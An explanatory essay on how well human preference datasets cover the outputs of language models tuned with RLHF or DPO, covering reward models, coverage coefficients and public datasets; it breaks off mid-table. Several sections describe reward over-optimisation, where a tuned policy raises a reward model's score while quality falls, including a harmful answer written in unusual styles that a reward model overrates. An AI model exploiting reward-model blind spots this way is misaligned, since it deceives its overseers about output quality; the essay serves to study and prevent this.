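# How well human preference datasets cover what a tuned language model produces

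## Preference data, reward models and tuned policies

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Pretraining first fits a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, and trains the network to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, developers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which of the two is better, and use thousands of these choices to adjust the model. The annotators compared responses that particular models generated before this adjustment. The adjusted model generates different responses, and annotators have judged few or none of them. *Coverage* is the degree to which the labelled data include the kinds of response that the adjusted model produces.

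Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In RL terms, a language model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Preference training starts from a *reference policy*, π₀, and ends with a *tuned policy*. The labelled responses come from a *data distribution*, μ. Many derivations assume that μ and π₀ are the same, but in practice μ is often a mixture of several older models, sometimes with human writing added.

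### One prompt through the pipeline

Researchers at OpenAI developed the pipeline in two papers, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). For the second, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One post is from a 20-year-old man who is nervous about his first date the next day. The two plan to cycle to the beach, and he asks what to bring and what to do.

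For each post, Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from several sources, including the supervised model, the current policy and the poster himself. The supervised model's summary of the beach post mentions a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and his two questions. In his own summary, the poster wrote that he was "terrified", but in the post he wrote only "a bit scared". Suppose an annotator reads both summaries and picks the supervised model's. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one *preference pair*, and the published dataset contains 64,832 of them. The choices are noisy. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

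Next, the developers fit a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y). The usual link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a coin-flip, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. Only differences enter the formula. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, so a score has no meaning except beside other scores for the same prompt.

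Then the policy trains against the reward model. It generates a new summary of the beach post, the reward model scores it, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable. No annotator needs to read any of this text. The tuned model's published summary mentions the cycling and ends with "Thanks!", and neither detail is in the other two summaries. The reward model still scores the new summary, although a comparison between the other two cannot show whether a closing thank-you improves it.

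The method works. Annotators preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

### Where the optimum puts its probability

Left to pursue reward alone, a policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and the objective becomes:

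maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π

The *KL divergence* KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average log ratio of two policies' probabilities, log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often produces responses that are rare under π₀. Reversing the order gives a different quantity, averaged over responses from π₀. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes KL(π ‖ π₀). According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues had already recognized this coverage problem, warning of the "large distributional shift" that a reward model faces once the policy has moved away from π₀.

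The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential in its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Training only approximates this optimum. In an experiment with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million sampled continuations, though further training closed most of the gap.

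A made-up prompt with three possible responses and β = 1 shows what the formula does.

| Response | Probability under π₀ | Reward | Probability under π_opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.56 |

C goes from one response in ten to more than half, yet if the labelled pairs consist of two independent draws from π₀, 81% of them do not contain C. B loses probability even though its reward is above the reference policy's average of 0.7. We can see why by taking logarithms of the solution. The log ratio of new to old probability is r(x, y)/β − log Z(x), so a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.28 here. That threshold is above the reference policy's average reward whenever rewards differ, because the exponential gives extra weight to the responses with the highest rewards.

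*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average log ratio over responses drawn from π₀ equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is negative whenever π differs from π₀. So if the labelled responses came from the reference policy, any tuning that changes the policy must lower their log probability on average. Individual labelled responses can still become more likely, as C does when a pair includes it. Typically, many common responses become slightly less likely and a few rare ones become much more likely, and a limited sample tends to miss the rare ones.

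The result depends on where the data came from. For a general data distribution μ, the average log ratio over the data is KL(μ ‖ π₀) − KL(μ ‖ π), which is positive when tuning has brought the policy closer to the data. This can happen when the labelled responses come from a different and better model. Whether tuning has moved a policy away from its data therefore has to be measured.

### Direct preference optimisation

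The same solution yields a training method with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). When they put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancelled, since it is the same for both responses to a prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), averaged over the preference pairs:

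L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Training on this loss resembles ordinary supervised learning. The policy generates no responses during training, and the loss uses only the probabilities of the two labelled responses.

DPO's loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely. This happens, for example, if the chosen response falls to half its old probability and the rejected one to a tenth. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports this shift towards responses outside the data in a real language model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on the Reddit summaries with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the log ratios of chosen and rejected summaries both declined, while the margin between them grew. Without it, there was little trend, and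 the chosen summaries stayed above their starting probability. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes π₀ imitate them, so any further change moves the policy away from them.

Unlike standard DPO, RL on a reward model trains the policy on its own responses. *On-policy data* are responses from the current version of the model being trained. *Off-policy data* are responses from any other source, such as other models, people, or earlier versions of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction from the one between online learning, where new data keep arriving, and offline learning, where the dataset is fixed. Standard DPO is both off-policy and offline. RL on a reward model is a hybrid, because its responses are on-policy but its preference labels usually come from a fixed, off-policy dataset, the same one DPO would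 use (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024, *The Importance of Online Data*).

RL still benefits from fresh samples, because it computes the KL penalty on text that the policy produces and the reward model can give a bad new habit a low score. But the reward model extrapolates that score from old labels, and where the extrapolation fails, training can raise the reward while quality falls (over-optimisation). DPO also extrapolates, through the reward implicit in the policy's own probabilities, and apparently does so less well. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of reward on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They performed about equally well on held-out data from the training source. On data from other sources, the explicit reward model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit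 reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

DPO and RL are both in current use. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs with β = 0.1, and *Thomson* (2026) describes DPO as a low-compute warm start before on-policy RL. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses RL instead of DPO in the final stage so that the reward applies to the policy's own responses. Its training used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but not the dataset's responses or labels. All scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. A coverage check for the tuned model would therefore need to examine the labels used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, because the HH-RLHF responses would reveal little.

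### Gaps in prompts, responses and people

A preference dataset can fail to match its use in three ways. Its prompts may differ from those users send. Its responses may differ from those the tuned policy gives, even to the same prompts. Its annotators may differ from the people the model is meant to serve.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, some from customers and some from annotators. The RL stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. Most of the responses that annotators compared came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with RL. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers.

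Lin and colleagues tested the first two gaps separately. For prompts, they trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. For responses, they kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, replaced its answers with new ones from two versions of a Llama 3 model, and had GPT-4 label the new answers. DPO's implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the same two gaps in theory. Their upper bound on the reward model's error multiplies a factor for the prompts by a factor for the responses, so two moderate mismatches can combine into a large one. They add that the two mismatches have different causes and need different remedies. For example, sampling new responses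 from the current policy does not add missing kinds of prompts.

In practice, the prompt gap can be hard to distinguish from the difficulty of the prompts. When Chang and colleagues tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with broader and more complex instructions, the reward rose slowly and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. They attributed this to the reward model's inability to score such prompts reliably. Its training data may have lacked prompts of that kind, or the prompts may be too hard for any reward model of its size.

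Preference datasets also have a gap in whose preferences they cover, which no sampling of prompts or responses will close. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response one reward. If half the annotators strongly prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the fitted rewards are equal, as they would be if no annotator had a preference. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Outsiders often cannot check who the annotators were. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, found considerable detail on the hiring and screening of annotators in a few early projects and none in recent ones. Exceptions include the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which records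 the personal opinions of 3,603 annotators in five countries. Labellers who had produced no training data for InstructGPT preferred its outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. This is mild evidence that the preference holds across contractors, but little evidence about the wider public.

An audit of a preference dataset assesses how much of a tuned policy's output lies outside what annotators judged, and whether this does harm. Tuning is supposed to move the policy some distance from the data, so distance alone is not evidence of harm. The auditor first decides what the data must cover. Offline RL theory offers a measure of this, the concentrability coefficient, which bounds how much more likely a response is under the policy than in the data. The auditor then examines the dataset, measures how far the policy has moved from it, and tests the reward model on the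 policy's own responses. If the reward model fails there, the auditor rules out other causes, such as noisy labels, before blaming coverage. It is worth paying for new labels, or restraining training so that the policy stays near the existing ones, only after these checks.

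## Deciding what the data must cover

A preference dataset contains a tiny share of the responses a language model could give, so an auditor has to decide which omissions matter. A missing response does no harm if the tuned policy never produces it. The risk comes from responses that are common under the policy but rare in the data. For a prompt x and response y, the ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) compares the response's probability under the policy, π, with its probability under the data distribution, μ. At a ratio of 80, the policy produces the response 80 times as often. The coverage conditions in offline RL theory each limit this ratio or a substitute for it, and they differ mainly in how many policies must satisfy the limit.

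### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error, meaning its score for a response minus the true reward. For one prompt, the average size of the error under the policy is

E_π|e| = Σ π(y) |e(y)| = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · |e(y)|

The last expression is an average over the data in which the ratio weights each error. Putting the largest ratio in place of all the others can only raise the total, so

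E_π|e| ≤ max[π(y)/μ(y)] × E_μ|e|

The multiplier, called a concentrability coefficient, is infinite if the policy produces a response that has zero probability in the data. A made-up prompt with three possible responses shows how large it can become in an ordinary case.

| Response | Probability in the data | Probability under the policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
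| C | 0.01 | 0.80 | 80 |

Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly and scores C 5 points too high. Its average error is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 on the data and 0.80 × 5 = 4 under the policy, larger by the full factor of 80. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 5-point error can turn an even match into a predicted 99% win. Held-out pairs from the same source would hardly reveal the error, because 98% of them do not contain C.

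The coefficient is an upper bound on how much the average error can grow, and the actual growth depends on where the errors lie. If the reward model is wrong by 0.05 on every response, the average error stays at 0.05. If all the error is on A, the average falls to 0.003. But training favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because the reward model overrates it.

A second version of the inequality uses an average ratio instead of the largest one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

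E_π|e| ≤ √(E_π[π(y)/μ(y)]) × √(E_μ[e²])

The mean ratio in the example is about 64, and its square root is 8.0. Multiplying this by the root-mean-square error on the data, 0.5, gives a bound of 4.0, almost exactly the true figure. The KL divergence from the data to this policy, KL(π ‖ μ), is about 3.4 nats, so an auditor who saw only that figure might think the shift is modest.

The bound by Tang and colleagues, with its separate factors for prompts and responses, is an application of this second version. If ρ is the distribution of prompts in use and ρ_L the distribution of labelled prompts, the two factors are:

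C_prompt = √(E_ρL[(ρ(x)/ρ_L(x))²])

C_policy = the largest value, over prompts, of √(E_μ[(π(y | x)/μ(y | x))²])

Suppose 90% of the labelled prompts ask for summaries and 10% ask for code, while users send equal numbers of each. C_prompt is then 1.7, and with a C_policy of 8.0 the product is about 13. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if the root-mean-square error on the data is below about 0.075. Developers cannot calculate that error from their dataset, because annotators record choices, not true rewards. C_policy is also the value for the worst prompt, so a single prompt on which the policy has moved far sets the factor for all of them. Sampling more prompts and responses during RL does not help, because it shrinks only a separate term of the bound.

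Reward error matters because of its effect on the tuned policy. Write J(π) for the KL-penalised objective under the true reward r*, and r̂ for the learned reward. Let π* be the best policy under r*, and π̂ the best under r̂. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*]

This holds because π̂ does at least as well as π* on the learned objective, and the KL terms cancel. A reward model can therefore do damage by underrating the responses of the best policy or by overrating those of the policy that training produces. To rule out both, the data must cover both policies. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that overrating is harder to control, because the tuned policy and the reward errors both depend on the same data.

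### Coverage conditions from strongest to weakest

| Condition | Requirement | Coefficient in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | π(y \| x)/μ(y \| x) ≤ C for all policies, prompts and responses | 100 |
| Coverage within a KL ball | The same limit, only for policies with KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ ε | 22 if ε = 0.5 |
| Single-policy concentrability | E_π[π(y \| x)/μ(y \| x)] ≤ C for one chosen policy | 64 |
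| Feature coverage | V(π) ≼ C · V(μ) for one chosen policy | Depends on the features |

*Global coverage* allows for any policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. The coefficient is therefore 100 here, which is one divided by the smallest probability in the data. Xiong and colleagues argue that standard methods need a dataset that covers all prompts and responses uniformly, and that this is extremely hard to achieve because there are so many possible responses.

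A *KL ball* is the set of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. If the data came from the reference policy (μ = π₀), a policy in the example can raise the probability of C from 1% to 22% with a KL divergence of only half a nat. Once the radius reaches about 4.6 nats, the ball contains every policy, so the condition becomes global coverage.

*Single-policy concentrability* concerns one policy, usually the one whose quality the tuned policy should match. Some theorists use the largest ratio for that policy, which is never below the mean. The mean ratio equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, E_μ[(π/μ − 1)²]. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) defines the divergence as half that expectation, so formulas from different papers can look inconsistent even when they agree.

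*Feature coverage* represents each response by a vector of features φ(x, y). V(π) is the covariance matrix of those features under the policy π. The symbol ≼ means that, in every direction of feature space, the policy's variance is at most C times the variance in the data. A response in the data can then cover other responses with similar features.

### What DPO and reinforcement learning need

The condition the data must meet depends on the training method. Song and colleagues assume that μ = π₀ and that each method has learned a reward (for DPO, the implicit reward) with a small mean squared error ε on the data. They prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C_global √ε. For RL on a reward model, the bound is a constant times C_ball √ε, where the ball has radius 2R′/β and R′ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

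The radius follows from the learned objective, on which the policy that RL produces does at least as well as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The RL policy's own penalty, β KL(π ‖ π₀), therefore cannot exceed its gain in learned reward. That gain is at most 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. The argument needs bounded rewards, and developers can impose a bound by clipping or normalising the reward. DPO's implicit reward, a log ratio of probabilities, has no natural bound.

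DPO can fail to penalize a policy for giving responses that are missing from its data, as an example with three responses shows. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives y₃. The true rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0, and β = 1, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. Another policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of about 0.452 each and y₃ the remaining 0.095. Its implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both log(0.452/0.5) = −0.1, so it is wrong by only 0.1 on everything in the data, and it ranks the two responses correctly. No labelled pair contains y₃, so DPO's loss is the same for both policies. But the second policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its J is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that some policy of this kind exists whenever global coverage fails.

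That proof shows that a policy can be bad even if its implicit reward is accurate on the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this does not mean DPO would find such a policy. A small experiment by Song and colleagues partly addresses this question. They assigned random rewards to 500 responses, sampled 10,000 pairs from half of them, and trained a policy with DPO, with nothing linking one response to another. The average probability of the unseen responses rose during training, although the data held no information about their quality.

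RL's smaller coefficient can still be very large. A bounded KL divergence limits only the average log ratio, so a single response can have a much higher ratio. Song and colleagues calculate that a response's ratio can be as large as exp(KL/π(y | x)). With a KL divergence of 1 nat, a response that the policy gives one time in ten can have a ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If that response is a habit that appears across many prompts, 100,000 labelled pairs from the reference policy would contain it about once.

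The ball may also be large. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, its radius is 100 nats. It then includes a policy that always gives one response whose original probability was e⁻¹⁰⁰, so the local condition is hardly easier to meet than the global one. The two theorems therefore give RL an advantage over DPO only to the extent that the KL penalty is strong and the rewards have a narrow range. Song and colleagues suggest that RL's separate reward model may also generalise better. Their theorems don't cover this possibility, but Lin and colleagues' comparisons of explicit and implicit rewards support it.

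Covering one good policy is not enough for either method. Huang and colleagues construct a prompt with four responses and n labelled pairs. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest of the time. The true reward is 1 for a₁, 0.5 for a₀ and 0 for the others. A policy that always gives a₀ has a coefficient of only 2, so the data cover it well.

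With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that the dataset contains neither a₁ nor a₂. The data then fit the true rewards and an alternative with the rewards of a₁ and a₂ swapped equally well. If training produces the alternative and β = 0.05, the KL-regularised optimum gives a₂ more than 99% of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.255 under the reference policy to about 0.002, whereas a policy that always gives a₀ would average 0.5. In this construction, DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-regularised objective, so RL on the same reward model would fail in the same way. This is consistent with a conjecture by Song and colleagues that RL with a KL penalty needs more than single-policy coverage.

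Methods that penalise uncertain responses more heavily, such as Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimisation, can work with only single-policy coverage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats a guarantee under single-policy coverage as the standard for avoiding over-optimisation, and lists DPO among the methods that require coverage of all policies.

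Good coverage does not guarantee success either. Gopalan and colleagues give an example where the reference policy produces three responses equally often, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Nearly all the labelled pairs compare the first response with the third. DPO correctly learns that the first is better, but it can only make the first response more likely by making the second, which is the best of the three, less likely. With β = 2, the second response's probability falls from 33% to 19%, and the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If all three comparisons were equally common, DPO would move θ the other way. Song and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because this policy cannot express a reward that is accurate on the data. The example gives auditors a reason to check which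 responses annotators compared with each other, as well as which ones they saw.

### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data. Lukas Fluri (2025), summarising a co-authored paper, uses the term *error-regret mismatch* for a reward model that has a low error on its training distribution but leads to a poor policy. *Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is *safe* for a given error limit and regret limit if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy below the regret limit.

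At first the results are encouraging. If the data give every response some probability, a small enough error always makes them safe. The difficulty is how small. For one prompt and an unregularised policy, the requirement is roughly

error < (smallest probability in the data) × (allowed regret)/√2

where the error is a fraction of the full range of rewards. In the earlier example, the rarest response has probability 0.01. To keep regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be less than 0.07% of the reward range. The paper proves that no analysis could relax this requirement by more than a factor of √2.

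The reverse result starts with a fixed permitted error. The data are unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below that error. A reward model can give those responses the highest scores and still stay within the permitted error, because they barely affect its average. Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Annotators will have seen almost no answers in some of these styles, so the reward model can overrate one of them with little effect on its average error.

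No mixture of data can remove the problem at a fixed error. Suppose the permitted error is 0.01 and there are at least 100 harmful styles with no responses in common. Their probabilities in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one style has a probability of 0.01 or less. A reward model can therefore meet the permitted error and still misjudge that style. Developers can still collect more data on the styles that worry them most.

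A KL penalty does not always remove the problem. The paper also proves that data from the reference policy are unsafe for KL-regularised training if every prompt has a bad response that is sufficiently unlikely under that policy. Fluri expects language models to meet this condition because they concentrate their probability on a very small fraction of possible responses.

The theorem allows the reward model to output any number, whereas Song and colleagues assume a limit on its scores. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a lead of about 46β in reward to become common. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the largest possible lead is 10. The response therefore stays rare when β = 1, which requires a lead of about 46, but can become common when β = 0.1, which requires about 4.6.

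These are all worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one harmful reward model is compatible with it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. The results are strongest as an argument against inferring that a reward model is safe from its low average error, but they don't estimate how often such a model will fail.

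### Why ratios explode for long responses

The examples so far had three or four responses, but a real language model can produce vastly more. It computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every response, a probability above zero. Every ratio is therefore finite, at least if developers sampled the labelled responses without cutting off unlikely tokens. But a finite ratio can be too large to use. In the counterexample for DPO, suppose the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of 10⁻²⁰ instead of zero. The KL divergence drops from infinity to about 4 nats, but the ratio for y₃ is still about 10¹⁹.

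Global coverage is impossible in practice for text of any substantial length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²⁴⁹ different 53-token summaries, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less. The ratio for a single policy also grows quickly with response length, because it is the product of the ratios for each token in the response. If a policy makes each token in a 500-token response 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is about 5 × 10²⁰.

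Measurements on real models confirm that this happens. Song and colleagues trained two models with DPO to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 44.9 nats for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 nats for the one with 2.8 billion. The mean ratio is never less than e^KL, which is about 3 × 10¹⁹ for the smaller model. If the labelled summaries had come from the reference policy, the second inequality would multiply the root-mean-square error by at least 5 billion. Yet GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the two models' summaries in 42% and 44% of comparisons. The bound is valid but far too loose to predict how these models behaved.

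The tail of the distribution of ratios is sometimes more useful than the mean. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a pretrained model covers its training text and defines a *coverage profile*, the probability that the ratio is at least some number N. In the paper's graph reasoning task, KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on length.

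The same definition works with the tuned policy in the numerator and the data distribution in the denominator. Splitting responses into those with ratios below N and the rest gives

E_π|e| ≤ N × E_μ|e| + (largest possible error) × P_π[π(y | x)/μ(y | x) ≥ N]

This bound can stay small despite a few extreme ratios if the policy rarely produces the responses that have them. Suppose the average error on the data is 0.05, no error exceeds 5, and 5% of the policy's responses have ratios of at least 10. The average error under the policy is then at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, however large those ratios are. In the three-response example, 80% of the policy's responses have ratios above the same threshold, and the bound is 4.5. The profile helps when a small share of responses accounts for most of the shift, but much less when the typical response has a log ratio of 45 nats, because almost every ratio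 then exceeds any useful N.

### Generalisation through shared features

A reward model does not learn about each response separately. If a summary that no annotator has seen differs from a labelled one by a single word, a good reward model will give the two similar scores. The enormous ratios above ignore this because they are calculated for whole responses and treat any two different strings as unrelated. Feature coverage takes the similarity between responses into account.

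Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, r*(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The data contain only the first two. Comparing them reveals half the difference between the two weights. The third response differs from the first by the whole of that difference, so doubling the measured gap gives its reward. If the weights are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and both RL and DPO can correctly move probability to a response that no annotator has seen. (Song and colleagues print the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst of the three.)

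Suppose the data are split evenly between the first and second responses, and the policy's outputs between the first and third. The ratio for the third response is infinite because the data never include it. But the policy's features spread only twice as far as those in the data, in the same direction, so their variance is four times as large and the feature coefficient C is 4. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that the feature coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio and may be far smaller.

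Xiong and colleagues give a version for pairs, which suits preference data because annotators only ever compare responses. Let Δφ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, and let

Σ = λI + the sum of Δφ Δφᵀ over all labelled pairs

where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The error on a new pair is then at most √(Δφᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δφ) times the total error on the labelled pairs, the square root of their summed squared errors (plus a small term from λ). This factor is small when many labelled pairs differ in the same way as the new pair. For example, if thousands of pairs contrast a short summary with a long one, the reward model has a firm basis for judging length. It has no such basis for judging a closing thank-you if no pair differs in that respect. As labelled pairs accumulate, the number of times a new pair can exceed a given level of unfamiliarity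 is limited roughly in proportion to the number of features. The length of the responses does not enter.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues used 100 responses with 16 shared features and labelled 10,000 pairs from the first 50 responses. The best response was among those left out. Both RL and DPO raised its probability and lowered that of the labelled responses annotators preferred. In the earlier experiment, where responses shared no features, DPO moved probability to unseen responses regardless of their quality. Labelled responses lost probability to unseen ones in both experiments, so an auditor cannot tell from this shift alone whether training is extrapolating well.

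The argument rests on the strong assumptions that the features are fixed in advance and that a weighted sum of them reproduces the true reward. Kim and colleagues also assume that training can reach the best policy. A real reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer, but it learns those activations partly from the preference data. If every long summary in the data is accurate, training does little to make the model represent length and accuracy separately. The model will then overrate long summaries that contain mistakes, and a covariance matrix computed from the same activations will not reveal the gap. Coverage still matters even when all the assumptions hold. Kim and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of any method limited to a fixed dataset grows with the feature coefficient.

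Feature coverage is the most realistic of the conditions, but only a test on the policy's own responses can show whether the features are the right ones. For planning, an auditor can use features that people can name, such as length, format, language and whether the response refuses the request. The simplest method is to sort responses into categories and compare how common each category is in the labelled data and in the policy's output. If 2% of the labelled summaries use bullet points and 40% of the policy's do, the ratio for that category is 20, however many different summaries it contains. This ratio is meaningful if the reward model's errors are similar throughout the category. Otherwise, the auditor needs finer categories, and if they become fine enough, the ratios are as unmanageable as those for single responses.

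### Setting a requirement

No dataset can cover every policy, so the requirement must specify which policies to cover. The inequality for J(π*) − J(π̂) involves two, the policy developers want (π*) and the policy training produces (π̂). Neither exists before training, so developers can only approximate them, for example with strong responses from other models and samples from an earlier tuning run. After training, the tuned policy itself is available.

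Labelled responses from the tuned policy itself improve coverage very effectively. If they make up a share c of the data for each prompt, every response has a probability in the data of at least c times its probability under the policy. The ratio of policy probability to data probability therefore can't exceed 1/c. A share of 10% keeps the coefficient at or below 10 for text of any length. The guarantee applies to the policy that generated the samples, and it weakens as further training changes that policy.

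For ordinary quality, developers should set the required coverage by how often the policy produces each kind of response. Rare and dangerous kinds need a minimum number of labels of their own. If 10% of 50,000 labelled pairs come from the policy, they contain 10,000 of its responses, so a response it gives once in 10,000 samples will appear about once. That may be acceptable for an awkward summary, which has a negligible effect on average quality, but not for instructions on building a bomb. Annotators will see enough of the rare and dangerous responses only if developers collect them deliberately.

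## Taking stock of what a preference dataset contains

The coverage ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) depends on the data distribution μ, but no dataset comes with μ written down. An auditor has to reconstruct it from records of how the developers collected the data. The most useful records show which models wrote the responses, in what proportions and when, because a response that none of those models would write cannot be in the data. The auditor also needs to know how long the responses are, how many turns and languages they span, and who judged them. The auditor can learn this mostly by reading papers and counting rows, which may reveal a gap before anyone computes a divergence.

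### The main public datasets

Stiennon and colleagues collected OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, which are between summaries of Reddit posts. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, a practice known as red-teaming. Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit comments and contains no model output. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), it pairs comments on the same post and counts one as preferred if it was posted later than the other but scored higher.

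GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback by scoring several models' responses for instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the size of the version converted into pairs. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) uses an early release of its data. PRISM records its annotators' demographics and values (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, *MixDPO*, 2026). The annotators rated responses from 1 to 100 in conversations that were unguided, about values or about controversial subjects (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents Nvidia's human-labelled dataset.

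| Dataset | Size | Labels from | Responses from | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR comparisons (2020) | 64,832 pairs | Contractors | People, and models of up to 6.7 billion parameters | 24–48 tokens, one turn, English |
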